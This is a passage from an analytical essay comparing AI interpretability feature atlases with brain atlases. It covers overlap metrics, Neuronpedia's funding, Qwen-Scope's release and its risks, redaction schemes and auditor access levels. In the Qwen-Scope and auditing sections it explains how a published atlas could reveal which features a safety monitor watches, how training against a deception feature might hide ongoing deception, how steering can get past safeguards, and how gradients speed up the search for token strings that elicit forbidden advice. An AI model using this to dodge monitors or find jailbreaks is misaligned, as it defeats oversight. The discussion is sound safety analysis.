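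Differences between people cannot explain all the disagreement between atlases. Bohland and colleagues applied eight labelling methods to the left hemisphere of one brain, the Colin27 template, and compared the results. They measured overlap in both directions:

P(i | j) = (volume shared by regions i and j) / (volume of region j)

One atlas has a region called "Superior Temporal", and another has one called "Superior Temporal Gyrus". Only about 33% of the first region lies inside the second, while 36% lies inside the second atlas's "Middle Temporal Gyrus". A researcher who matched these regions by name would therefore pick the one with the smaller overlap.

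On average, a region in one atlas overlapped nearly five regions in another. The atlases matched best on large structures deep in the brain, such as the thalamus, and less well on the cortex. Even for the deep structures, it was mainly the outlines that matched. *Toward a Common Terminology for the Thalamus*, a later study, found that the parts inside the thalamus rarely matched one to one across atlases.

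To judge how well the atlases agreed overall, Bohland and colleagues compared them with maps that divided the same brain at random into similar numbers of regions. On a standard score, only 3 of 21 pairs of atlases agreed more than pairs of random maps did. That score penalizes an atlas for dividing another's region into smaller parts. On a second score, which allows for such subdivisions, most pairs did better than chance, but several pairs that included a version of the Talairach atlas did not. Much of that failure comes from poor alignment between the Talairach brain and the template, so it doesn't mean that the anatomists disagreed completely about where the regions are.

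The two-way measure would suit AI features well. Suppose one atlas has a "deception" feature that fires on 1,000 passages, another has one that fires on 200, and 180 passages activate both. Then 90% of the second feature's passages activate the first, but only 18% of the first feature's passages activate the second. The second feature is probably a special case of the first. A reader could miss this relationship if given only the shared label, which makes the features look equivalent, or a single overlap score, which makes them look as if they have little in common.

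Maps of the human neocortex show signs of converging. *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* notes that three groups using different methods each arrived at about 180 areas, although similar totals do not guarantee similar borders. Names are still inconsistent, particularly for brain networks, which are groups of areas whose activity rises and falls together. Uddin, Betzel and colleagues (2023) addressed the attempt to agree on terms in *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*. *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* attributes the inconsistency to the lack of a standard for naming networks, and offers software to measure how a new result corresponds to known ones. Measuring overlap is probably easier than agreeing on names, because researchers can do it without giving up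 the names they prefer.

### Open and restricted data

The Human Connectome Project publishes most of its data, but not all of it on the same terms.

| Tier | Examples of contents | How to get access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Brain images, most behavioural results, age within a five-year range | Accept the terms of use |
| Restricted | Family relationships, exact age, handedness, ethnicity, weight, drug test results, parents' psychiatric illnesses | Apply individually and agree to further rules |

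The project restricts access to some data to protect participants' privacy. Many participants are twins or siblings, and a relative or acquaintance who knew a few facts about a family might recognize them. The project's *WU-Minn HCP Terms for Access to Restricted Data* (2022) explain that some details could identify a person when combined, while others could embarrass or harm someone if they leaked. Every member of a research team must apply separately, and approved researchers may not share the data with unapproved colleagues.

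The rules also cover what researchers publish. In an example from the Human Connectome Project, a researcher may publish a chart that plots memory-related brain activity against exact age for about 70 people. The researcher may not also print the activity scores of four individuals beside their brain images, because a reader could look up those scores in the chart and work out the people's ages.

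An AI atlas could need a similar rule about combinations, because a list of features that affect refusals is more dangerous if the developer also offers steering. The atlas could also raise privacy concerns directly if the developer illustrated features with passages from users' conversations.

Restricted access would be harder to trust in AI. The Human Connectome Project restricts data to protect its participants, and it has little to gain from hiding a particular result. A developer that controlled access to the restricted part of its own atlas could use the same procedure to keep out critics or hide embarrassing features. An independent body could decide who gets access, or at least check that the restricted entries met published criteria.

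### Where the comparison breaks down

Neuroscientists need a map of the typical brain because the next patient's brain will differ from every brain in the atlas. An AI developer, however, can copy a model exactly. Everyone who uses a given version of a model can be using the same weights, so an atlas of those weights applies to every copy and is useful even if the model doesn't resemble any other.

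A developer can also record every activation in a model, remove one feature, and run the same text again with nothing else changed. To map a fly's brain, researchers cut it into thin slices or mill it away, so they cannot go back to the living animal to check a doubtful connection. Schlegel and colleagues estimated that differences of up to 30% in the strength of a connection could be due to measurement errors alone. Even in the male fly's connectome, only about 40% of the detected synaptic connections have a fully checked neuron at both ends.

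A failure to recur therefore means something different for an AI feature than for a fly cell type. If a cell type is missing from a second fly, the flies may differ or the researchers may have made a mistake. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations describe the same model, so any disagreement between them must come from the training method. The developer can test a feature found in only one dictionary by steering with it and checking whether the model behaves as the label predicts. A feature that passes may deserve an entry in the atlas even if it never recurs, although the test would not show that it is the best unit for describing the model.

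Complete measurements do not settle how to divide a model into parts. Researchers can study the same open-weight models in full, but they still disagree about whether to divide them into neurons or learned features.

These advantages are also limited to people who have the weights. Anyone who doubts the borders of area 55b can download the Human Connectome Project's brain scans of 1,113 people and redraw the borders. Readers of a closed model's atlas have no equivalent data unless the developer publishes the activations or lets someone else run the model.

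## Neuronpedia and EBRAINS: who pays for an atlas and keeps it running

Sceptics can use the Human Connectome Project's scans to redraw the borders of area 55b only while someone pays to keep the scans online. Public AI atlases rely heavily on one small organization, Neuronpedia, to keep them online. Neuronpedia received its first grant, of $2,500, in July 2023, and now hosts work by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic. Governments and one billionaire have spent far more on brain atlases, with mixed results.

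### From a game to a shared host

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model. Visitors first labelled neurons by playing a role-playing game on the site (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and rebuilt the site for researchers.

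In November 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, including 50 million searchable entries. That month the site announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have no community explanation. The search total also understates what the site holds. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 alone.

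### A standard that nobody voted on

Neuronpedia's entries have a common format. For example, feature 26336 in one dictionary for Pythia 70M has the label "references to monkeys and other primates". The entry also lists the labelling method, the model that wrote the label (GPT-4o mini) and the text sample used (32,768 passages of 128 tokens each), and shows that the label has no quality score. Entries from Google's and Alibaba's dictionaries use the same format, so one program can read both through the site's programming interface, which opened in March 2024.

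Neuronpedia also has a format for graphs, which trace how features lead to a particular answer. Researchers can paste a graph into a checker that lists any errors and missing fields. The site includes some graphs that Anthropic made for Claude Haiku 3.5, so even a closed model can be shown in this format, though these graphs cover only selected findings.

Outsiders have built on these formats. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences. The tool searches any graph in Neuronpedia's format for small recurring patterns, a technique from systems biology. Another tool, by Melissa Wessel, displays two features side by side, such as one from a base model and one from its chat version.

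Neuronpedia's parent organization, Decode Research, also maintains SAELens, a software library for training and loading dictionaries. The main developer of SAELens is David Chanin, who audited SAEBench. Neuronpedia hosts SAEBench results, and SAELens now includes another benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features.

The newest tool, interp-engine, standardizes where researchers take their measurements. It defines 34 "hook points", named places in a model where a program can read or change activations, and uses the same names for every design from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The launch post, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), reports that comparing the tool's results for more than 50 models with those of other software revealed errors in some of the other programs. Without such checks, two laboratories could report different activations for the same model because of a software bug.

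These tools do most to settle two of the five things a standard could specify, how to name units and where to measure them. They don't settle which unit to map or how to score quality, and the format still changes to suit new research. When OpenAI contributed a small model trained only on Python code, Neuronpedia needed a new page layout because the model's negative activations also carried meaning. The usual labelling method produced labels like "snippets of code", so the team wrote a new one and simplified the sample text. A formal standards committee would probably have taken much longer to agree on these changes, but Neuronpedia can also alter its format without consulting anyone. Lin promised in 2025 to make and document major changes more carefully, because other people could now run their own copies of the site.

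### Who pays for Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's first $2,500 came through Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists the donors that followed: the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $133,000 for Decode Research, from money given by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Neuronpedia's current list of supporters also includes Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, but gives no amounts.

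In early 2024, Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year. The request, Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, gives monthly costs that come to roughly the following over a year:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 |
| Founder's living costs | $60,000 to $84,000 |
| Servers and databases | $36,000 to $60,000 |
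| Contractors and other help | $36,000 |

Servers and databases made up 14% to 24% of the request. Most of the rest would have supported one person, who was working more than 70 hours a week. Earlier grants had run out by 9 February 2024, and Lin was paying the bills personally until the Long-Term Future Fund provided funding. The server costs are now out of date because the site then hosted data for GPT-2 small, which can just about run on an ordinary processor. It now runs models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, which need expensive graphics processors (GPUs).

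Google DeepMind trained the dictionaries in the first Gemma Scope, but making entries with examples and labels for the features was a separate expense. In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Lin's team applied for a grant to make them for 40 million features. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. According to the application, the parties had agreed on an amount, but it does not give the figure.

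Lin at first left out most of the details, worried that Google DeepMind might not want them revealed. When another funder asked for more transparency, Lin added the details, reasoning that the project was already public. The incident was minor, but it shows that a host may hold back information to stay on good terms with a developer, even without being asked.

Anthropic's support creates a similar risk. Five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia featured in November 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellows programme. This may reflect how much useful work Anthropic publishes, and there is no sign that the company has influenced what the site displays. The conflict of interest is limited for now because the site has no atlas of Claude. If it hosted one, Anthropic would be paying an organization that had to decide whether to highlight a badly labelled deception feature in Claude.

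Neuronpedia has released its code and data under the permissive MIT licence, according to Decode's fundraising page. If the site came under pressure or ran out of money, others could copy it and keep it running.

### What became of earlier viewers

OpenAI launched Microscope in 2020 so that readers could follow a link to check a claim about a neuron in a vision model. The links also showed which model the claim was about, since researchers used five versions of one popular network. OpenAI noted that making the pictures of neurons could take hundreds of GPU hours, and planned to add more models and techniques within months. The announcement has no later update saying whether it added them or whether anyone still maintains the collection.

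OpenAI made its next public atlas in 2023 by having GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Most of the descriptions were poor. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of them, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. But OpenAI released the data, viewer and code, and Lin used the data and code to start Neuronpedia.

Goodfire opened a steering interface for Llama 3 in September 2024, after filtering out many harmful features. It asked safety researchers who wanted those features to email it. The interface closed less than a year and a half later, and Goodfire has also retired the API behind it. Visitors to Neuronpedia can still browse a different Goodfire dictionary, for Llama 3.3 70B.

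Data that others can reuse is more likely to survive than a website that only its owner can run, and it is much cheaper to keep. At a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte per month, storing five terabytes costs around $100 a month. Running models for visitors, fixing software and paying staff cost more. Maintainers also need to replace labels as better models become available. *Announcing Neuronpedia* said that the site's early explanations, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, were "not currently amazing".

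### Four ways of paying for a brain atlas

| Project | Main source of money | Sums and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for Brain Science | Paul Allen | $100 million in 2003; a further $300 million announced in 2012 |
| BRAIN Initiative, National Institutes of Health (NIH) share | US Congress | $680 million in 2023, $402 million in 2024, $321 million in 2025 |
| Human Brain Project | European Union and partners | About €607 million from 2013 to 2023, including €406 million from the EU |
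| EBRAINS | European Union, member institutions and countries | EU grant of €38 million for 2024 to 2026 |

The Allen Institute finished its first mouse atlas in 2006 for about $41 million, which left money from Allen's gift to maintain the atlas and start new ones. The Institute kept running after Allen died in 2018. But this arrangement depended on one man's interest in the brain, and other fields can't count on finding such a donor.

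The BRAIN Initiative shows how quickly public money can shrink. Its NIH budget fell by 53% between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years, although Congress kept the ordinary part at about $230 million. The rest came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that fixed yearly instalments in advance. These fell from $450 million in 2023 to $172 million in 2024 and $91 million in 2025. The last instalment, for 2026, was $195 million, so from 2027 the programme depends on what Congress decides each year. Laboratories had known the schedule since 2016, but many presumably hoped Congress would make up the difference.

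NIH paid separately for building the atlas and storing its data. In 2017 it announced about $250 million over five years for the network that took the census of mouse brain cells. Other grants support the archives that hold the data. This keeps the archives from being neglected within a large research project, but their grants also expire and need renewing.

The Human Brain Project faced a dispute over control before it ran into money problems. It began in October 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years, and its founder, Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a computer. In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more later signed it. The signatories thought the project was too narrow, objected to its plan to drop cognitive neuroscience from the core programme, and criticized how its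 leaders made decisions. They threatened to boycott the project if the Commission did not act.

A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in March 2015. A broader board replaced the three-person executive committee that included Markram, and cognitive neuroscience returned to the programme. The project then put more effort into shared atlases, data and software. When EU funding for the project ended in September 2023, nobody had achieved the original goal of simulating a whole human brain, but researchers could still use the atlases through EBRAINS.

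EBRAINS is a non-profit association in Brussels. The Human Brain Project's partners set it up in 2019, four years before the project's funding ended, and starting early probably helped it survive. Its EU grant is about €13 million a year, compared with roughly €61 million a year from all sources for the Human Brain Project. The comparison is rough because the grant also pays for new services and EBRAINS has other income. The grant runs only until the end of 2026, so EBRAINS has to look for new money every few years even though it was meant to be permanent.

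A permanent fund would avoid this. If it paid out 4% a year, it would need to be 25 times the annual cost. Covering Lin's 2024 server bill would have required a fund of $0.9 million to $1.5 million, and covering the whole $250,000 budget would have required $6.25 million. The fund would need to be larger to cover today's costs, but probably still far smaller than the Allen Institute's founding gift.

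### Who would control an AI atlas

The developer of a closed model is the natural one to pay for building its atlas, because only the developer can run the model and record its activations. If it also runs the website, it can decide which entries appear, how prominent they are and when the site closes. Goodfire removed features before launch and later shut its interface, as it was entitled to do. A rule could limit this power by requiring developers to deposit a dated copy of each atlas with an independent archive. The developer could then no longer delete an entry unnoticed, but it could still leave entries out of the deposit.

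With philanthropic funding, the host's managers would decide what to show, and donors would influence them mainly through the prospect of another grant. Several small donors are less likely to dictate content than one large one, but relying on them can be precarious, as Neuronpedia's early history shows. Philanthropy is also less independent of the developers than it looks. Manifund reports a widespread expectation that much Anthropic and OpenAI money will soon flow into AI safety, and says many of its best grant-makers have been employees of AI laboratories. These grant-makers may well be willing to embarrass their employers, but a host that relied on them would have reason to worry that they weren't.

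A government could make public access a condition of funding and appoint scientists to decide what the atlas should cover. It might also want to withhold entries about weapons or hacking, sometimes with good reason, but outsiders would struggle to judge whether a particular omission was justified. Finding experts would not be a serious obstacle. Joseph Bloom, for example, who helped turn Neuronpedia into a research tool, now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Sustaining the funding would be harder, given what happened to the BRAIN Initiative's budget. Taxpayers might also reasonably ask why they should pay to document a private company's product.

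Developers could instead share the cost of a common host through a voluntary consortium or a compulsory levy. Suppose that upkeep costs $3 million a year and five companies each pay $600,000. In a consortium, a company that disliked how the host presented its model could leave. The other four would then have to pay $750,000 each, or the host would have to cut its budget by a fifth. That threat alone might make the host's managers cautious. A levy would remove it, since a company would owe the money whatever the atlas showed.

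A levy therefore looks like the best of the four options for upkeep, provided that developers do not control the board that spends the money. But it would require a law, and developers in countries without one would not have to pay. The board could also cause conflict, as the Human Brain Project's leadership did, so it would need seats for outside researchers and published rules for removing entries. Even with good management, the host could publish only what developers gave it.

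## Qwen-Scope: what exposing model internals can cost

A developer might give a host less than a full atlas because publishing one has drawbacks. Alibaba's Qwen team accepted those drawbacks in spring 2026, when it released a large set of sparse autoencoders for seven open-weight models. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the autoencoders mainly as tools for building better models, but also warn that people could misuse them.

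Qwen-Scope contains 14 groups of dictionaries, two for each of seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The models have between 1.7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each group covers the residual stream at every layer, for a total of 544 dictionaries with about 32,000 to 131,000 features each. Six of the seven models are base versions, though Qwen says in the model card that it is reasonable in most situations to use the dictionaries on further-trained versions too. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page can browse the features but can't run the models there on new text.

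### Repairing a model with its features

Multilingual models sometimes switch to the wrong language in the middle of an answer. Deng and colleagues found that a feature for Chinese grows stronger over the last few tokens before a model switches to Chinese. When they subtracted the feature just before the switch, the model switched less often. Subtracting a feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference.

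They then built this into training by adding a penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of max(0, f(x) − α)

Here f(x) is the level of a Chinese feature while the model processes text in another language, α is its usual level in that language, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the usual level is 0.5, a level of 2.0 adds 1.5 to the penalty and a level of 0.3 adds nothing. The table gives the share of answers that contained unwanted Chinese after training.

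| Training method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81% | 0.96% |
| With added reinforcement learning | 0.66% | 0.70% |
| With a different penalty | 0.53% | 0.70% |
| With the feature penalty | 0.22% | 0.66% |

The features helped a lot in the smallest model, but in the larger one they did little better than the alternatives. In a run with less training data, the feature penalty also had side effects, lowering the 8B model's score on a general-knowledge test by 2.1 points and raising its coding score by 2.4.

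### What the terms can enforce

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. Their terms prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". They also prohibit producing harmful content that violates public order, good morals or "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses permission to use the tools, and the project's owner has the final say on what the terms mean.

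The ban fits poorly with the rest of the release. A company that used the dictionaries to stop its customer-service chatbot from slipping into Chinese would be changing a model for a commercial purpose. Deng and colleagues recommend this kind of use, but a strict reading of their terms might forbid it.

Once people have downloaded the files, Alibaba can do little to control them. The model card names a Qwen licence, and its text is probably the one in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. That text lets Alibaba end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then delete the files. But Alibaba would first have to discover the breach, which is difficult because the dictionaries run on the user's own computer and leave no obvious mark on a model's answers. Some users may never read the terms, because the SAELens library can load the files directly, as Decode Research's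 *qwen3.5-27b* page shows.

The terms may still deter companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They could also give Alibaba grounds to ask a hosting site to remove an altered model. Suing an anonymous user abroad would be much harder. The *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered earlier Alibaba models, puts disputes under Chinese law.

### Five costs and the replies to them

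Features that help developers repair a model can also be used to damage it. Language models occasionally get stuck repeating the same text, and Deng and colleagues found features that grow much stronger when this happens. Weakening these features made loops rarer, while strengthening them caused loops in normal answers. Developers can't simply remove them, because they are also active when a user asks the model to repeat a question.

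The team first hoped to steer models towards good answers and train on those. But steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning, and it sometimes made the text less fluent. They instead steered models into loops and used the results in training as examples of what to avoid, which reduced looping far more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. They explain that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". If so, such tools may be easier to use for damaging a model's behavior than for improving it.

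The reply is that steering affects only the copy of the model a person is running, so someone who makes their own copy repeat itself endlessly has harmed nobody. The danger is greater when a person wants harmful content or passes an altered model on to others. Goodfire expected that feature steering would become a way to get past models' safeguards, and saw this as useful for testing them.

**Exposed monitors.** A developer may watch certain features to detect harmful use, and anyone who knew which features were watched would know what to avoid. Such a monitor can use very few features. Deng and colleagues compared how often each feature fired on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, kept up to ten features from a layer, and flagged any new text that activated one of them. On English text, the best layers scored above 0.90 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum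 of 1.

A developer could publish labels for all 32,000 features in a layer and keep secret which ten it watches. This secrecy should protect a closed model fairly well, although readers could guess that a feature labelled "insults" was one of the ten. It protects an open-weight model poorly, because anyone can repeat the comparison used to find them, and Deng and colleagues needed only a tenth of their data to reach about 99% of the original performance.

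Publishing the passages that illustrate features could expose private or copyrighted text if they come from training data. Alibaba trained the Qwen-Scope dictionaries on its own unpublished pretraining data. It also says that it may use "de-identified user content" from Qwen Chat to improve its models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. It is unknown whether the dictionaries' training data included any of these conversations, and the released files contain only tables of numbers. But a developer that published the strongest examples of every feature from such data could reveal somebody's message or a page of a novel.

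Developers can avoid this by taking the examples from public text, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Sonnet, but they may then miss features that matter in conversation. Goodfire found that a dictionary trained on web text worked less well for chat than one trained on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. It suspected that many features that influence a chat model's behaviour fire on special tokens that occur only in chats.

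Deleting the passages may not protect privacy if the atlas still lists every feature that each passage activated. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tests whether private images and biometric data can be reconstructed from sparse activations. Most of the leaked information, including people's identities, came from which units were active, and how strongly they were active added little. The result may not carry over to text, and ordinary atlas entries reveal much less about any one passage. Still, a developer should treat a complete list of the features activated by a private passage as private too. Features may also help protect privacy. *PrivacyScalpel* (2025) proposes intervening on them so that language models leak less private information.

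**Exposing features can help competitors** by making training and testing cheaper. Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features in Qwen3 8B that their existing training examples never activated. They had other AI models write new examples from the features' labels and kept the ones that activated the intended feature.

| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Average handled correctly |
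|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 ordinary and 4,000 written for features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

With 8,000 examples, the team came within a point of the result for 120,000. The whole gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. The scores are also noisy, since 40,000 ordinary examples gave a worse average (70.25%) than 8,000 did. Features could also reduce testing. Questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of the features that GSM8K, an easier set, activated, so a developer might skip GSM8K.

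A competitor would have to run the model to copy the training method in full, because the team checked each new example against the model's activations. Someone with only the labels could still use them as a checklist of topics. Copying that hurts the developer may still help the public, for example if a rival learned to train a model that refused fewer harmless requests. Alibaba may also benefit when outsiders improve its models. One outside project, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, trained dictionaries for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model to help build a small "draft" model, which speeds up a larger model by guessing its next words.

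Text from an atlas could end up in the training data of later models. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) expect future models to read about how researchers measure their safety, and doubt that any filter would be completely reliable. They consider this much less important than the risk of speeding up AI progress. A retrained model would have different feature directions, so it would learn from an old atlas which concepts researchers look for, but not where to find them in its own activations.

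Developers could also train models directly against published features, as Deng and colleagues did with the feature for Chinese, where they could check the result by looking for Chinese in the answers. If a developer penalized a deception feature instead, the feature might stop activating while the model kept deceiving people in a way the dictionary did not capture. Hobbhahn and Chan call this "leaking the alignment test set" and want to keep some safety tests in reserve. Deng and colleagues suggest using features both to monitor models for deception and to guide their training, but using the same features for both would weaken the monitor. A developer could make this mistake with an unpublished dictionary too, so publication is only part of the problem.

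### The added risk for open and closed models

What an atlas adds depends on what people could do without it. They can already steer an open-weight model and make their own dictionaries of its features. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen AI, 2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 features for a single layer, which took about four hours to make on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, all 32 layers would take a little over five days.

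The result would be a cruder map than Alibaba's. Kroonen AI used only about 50 million tokens, and in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on a Gemma model, most features had not yet settled at that point. An official atlas therefore saves time and is probably of higher quality. It most helps people who could use a search box but couldn't train a dictionary.

People also alter open models without any atlas. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) describes two companies that did so. Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese, and an AI judge classed 98 of the answers as censored, compared with 4 for the company's altered version. Hirundo used extra training to change how Qwen3-Coder behaves. Both companies measured their own products, and anoni.net had found no independent replication by November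 1.

There is no sign that either company used Qwen-Scope, which does not cover Qwen3.8-27B. Their work shows that withholding an atlas would not have stopped people from changing these models. The definition of misuse is also open to dispute, since Alibaba could argue that an uncensored model violates its terms, while many users would call the change a repair. By November 1, anoni.net had found no response from the Qwen team.

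Outsiders cannot make their own atlas of a closed model, so one from the developer is worth more to the public than an atlas of an open-weight model. But its labels could also disclose more, including what the model learned from private data, which concepts the developer's monitors might watch, and other secrets that an open-weight developer has already given up. The added security risk is small unless the weights leak or the developer sells steering as a service, because outsiders cannot steer the model with labels alone.

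### Should researchers publish this work at all?

In their post, Hobbhahn and Chan discuss the broader worry that understanding neural networks makes it easier to build more powerful ones. They list good reasons to publish: more people can build on the work, newcomers can enter the field, and authors take more care and get feedback. But they expect interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety, and nobody can take back a published insight. They recommend showing the riskiest work only to a small, trusted group at first and publishing low-risk work widely.

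The people consulted disagreed about how openly to share interpretability research. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members would share research freely with each other but not with outsiders, and would promise not to use the results to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because researchers are not yet good at interpretability and need a large, active field to improve. Stephen Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

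In the comments on the post, one critic called publication a fairly straightforward good, since far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. Another commenter replied that it is "all one tech tree", meaning nobody can understand a network well enough to align it without also learning how to improve it. A third quoted the argument that interpretability tools improve, as cars did, through many small changes by the people who use them. If so, secrecy would do more harm than if the field were waiting for a single great insight.

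*Interpretability externalities case study* discusses a real example, H3, a language-model design from December 2022 whose creators credited Anthropic's interpretability research as an inspiration. Computation grows with the square of the text's length (n²) in the usual design but with n·log(n) in H3, so doubling the length of a long text takes a little over twice the computation instead of four times. One reply was that no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted in the best models. Another was that interpretability had produced just as few lasting advances in alignment.

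Qwen-Scope strengthens the evidence that interpretability work can improve capabilities. When Deng and colleagues used steered loops in training, the largest model they tried gained 5.8 points on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 1.1 from ordinary reinforcement learning. Some other scores fell slightly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues that researchers should actively look for methods that use analysis to improve models.

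This debate is mostly about methods and general insights, though. The method for training sparse autoencoders has been public for years, and withholding an atlas of one model would not make the method secret again. Hobbhahn and Chan considered it very low-risk to publish more evidence for a known kind of finding, and most atlas entries are evidence of that sort. Their caution applies more to a new training technique, such as the use of steered loops, than to a list of labels.

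### Redaction, delay and gated access

A developer can leave dangerous entries out of a published atlas, as Goodfire did with its Llama interface. Goodfire said it had removed "a significant portion" of the harmful features, example texts and user conversations but gave no count or list, so visitors could not tell how many features were missing or whether Goodfire had removed the right ones.

Redactions would be easier to check if the developer left a numbered stub in place of each missing entry. The stub could include a general reason, such as "weapons", and a fingerprint of the full entry (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text). A trusted inspector who later opened the entry could confirm that the developer had not rewritten it. If the inspector opened the entries behind 300 randomly chosen stubs and found every redaction justified, we could be about 95% confident that fewer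 than 1% of all the redactions were unjustified (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Stubs for redacted features can backfire if the developer also releases the dictionary. An attacker could use the feature numbers on the stubs to look up the directions of the most sensitive features. The developer could also delete those directions, but the dictionary would then be least accurate on the passages that auditors care about most.

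Developers could also publish the numbers and withhold the text. *REINS-SAE*, a set of dictionaries from a 2026 paper on strengthening refusals in Qwen3.5 models, comes without its training text or the passages that show when features fire. This protects the text and makes the dictionaries only slightly harder to verify, because outsiders can run their own passages through the public models. If the model were closed, readers could neither label nor test the directions in such a release.

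Delaying the atlas would give the developer time to change its monitors, and the developer's commercial secrets would lose value. But outsiders might receive the atlas after most users had moved to a newer model. Qwen-Scope covered Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in spring 2026, and by the end of October Interpretic AI was already altering Qwen3.8. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the whole atlas when it launched the model, so that readers could later confirm that nobody had edited the atlas. Readers could test the labels only if the developer kept the old model running. A delay also protects less if the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, because many of its features will probably have the same directions.

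Gated access lets approved people see what the public cannot, as with the Human Connectome Project's restricted data. Goodfire published no criteria for approving the safety researchers who asked to see the features it had removed. Sharing across several organizations is also harder than it sounds. When a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post asked how it would work and whether anyone had tried it, a supporter of secrecy replied that they mostly meant keeping work within a single research group. Readers without access have to trust the people who have it, and they have more reason to if those people can publish unfavourable findings without the developer's permission.

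## Private access for evaluators and disclosure law

Outside evaluators get the deepest form of gated access when they work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access to its internal systems as employees have. Such evaluators can study evidence that no company would put on a public website, but everyone else has to rely on what the company lets the evaluators write about it.

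### Queries, activations and weights

An evaluator with black-box access can only send text to a model and read its answers. METR (2026) had this kind of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an API for ten business days before the model's release. METR ran five tasks to estimate how much the model could speed up AI research, and did not try to find out whether it had particular alignment properties.

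*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on a model of any design and show how it actually behaves, but they are poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and his co-authors, makes the best-known case for giving auditors deeper access. It argues that white-box access to a model's weights, activations and gradients lets auditors interpret the model more thoroughly, train it further and attack it more effectively.

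A gradient measures how a small change at one point in a model would affect its output. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any string of 20 tokens can make a model give forbidden advice, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are about a million ways to change one token in the string (20 × 50,000), and an auditor limited to queries has to try them one by one. With gradients, a single pass through the model estimates the effect of them all:

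change in L ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∂L/∂e_old

Here L is the model's error in producing the forbidden advice, and e_old and e_new are the lists of numbers that represent the old and new tokens. The estimate is rough, so the auditor tests the few hundred most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to a developer's code, data, documents and internal test results, which helps auditors decide what to look for.

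| Access | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Tests of behaviour on any text | The cause of the behaviour |
| Activations | Tests of an atlas's labels, and new dictionaries | Ways to alter the model |
| Weights | Steering, gradients and further training | How the company trained, uses and monitors the model |
| Documents and staff | Training records, incident logs and monitoring results | Direct tests of the model |

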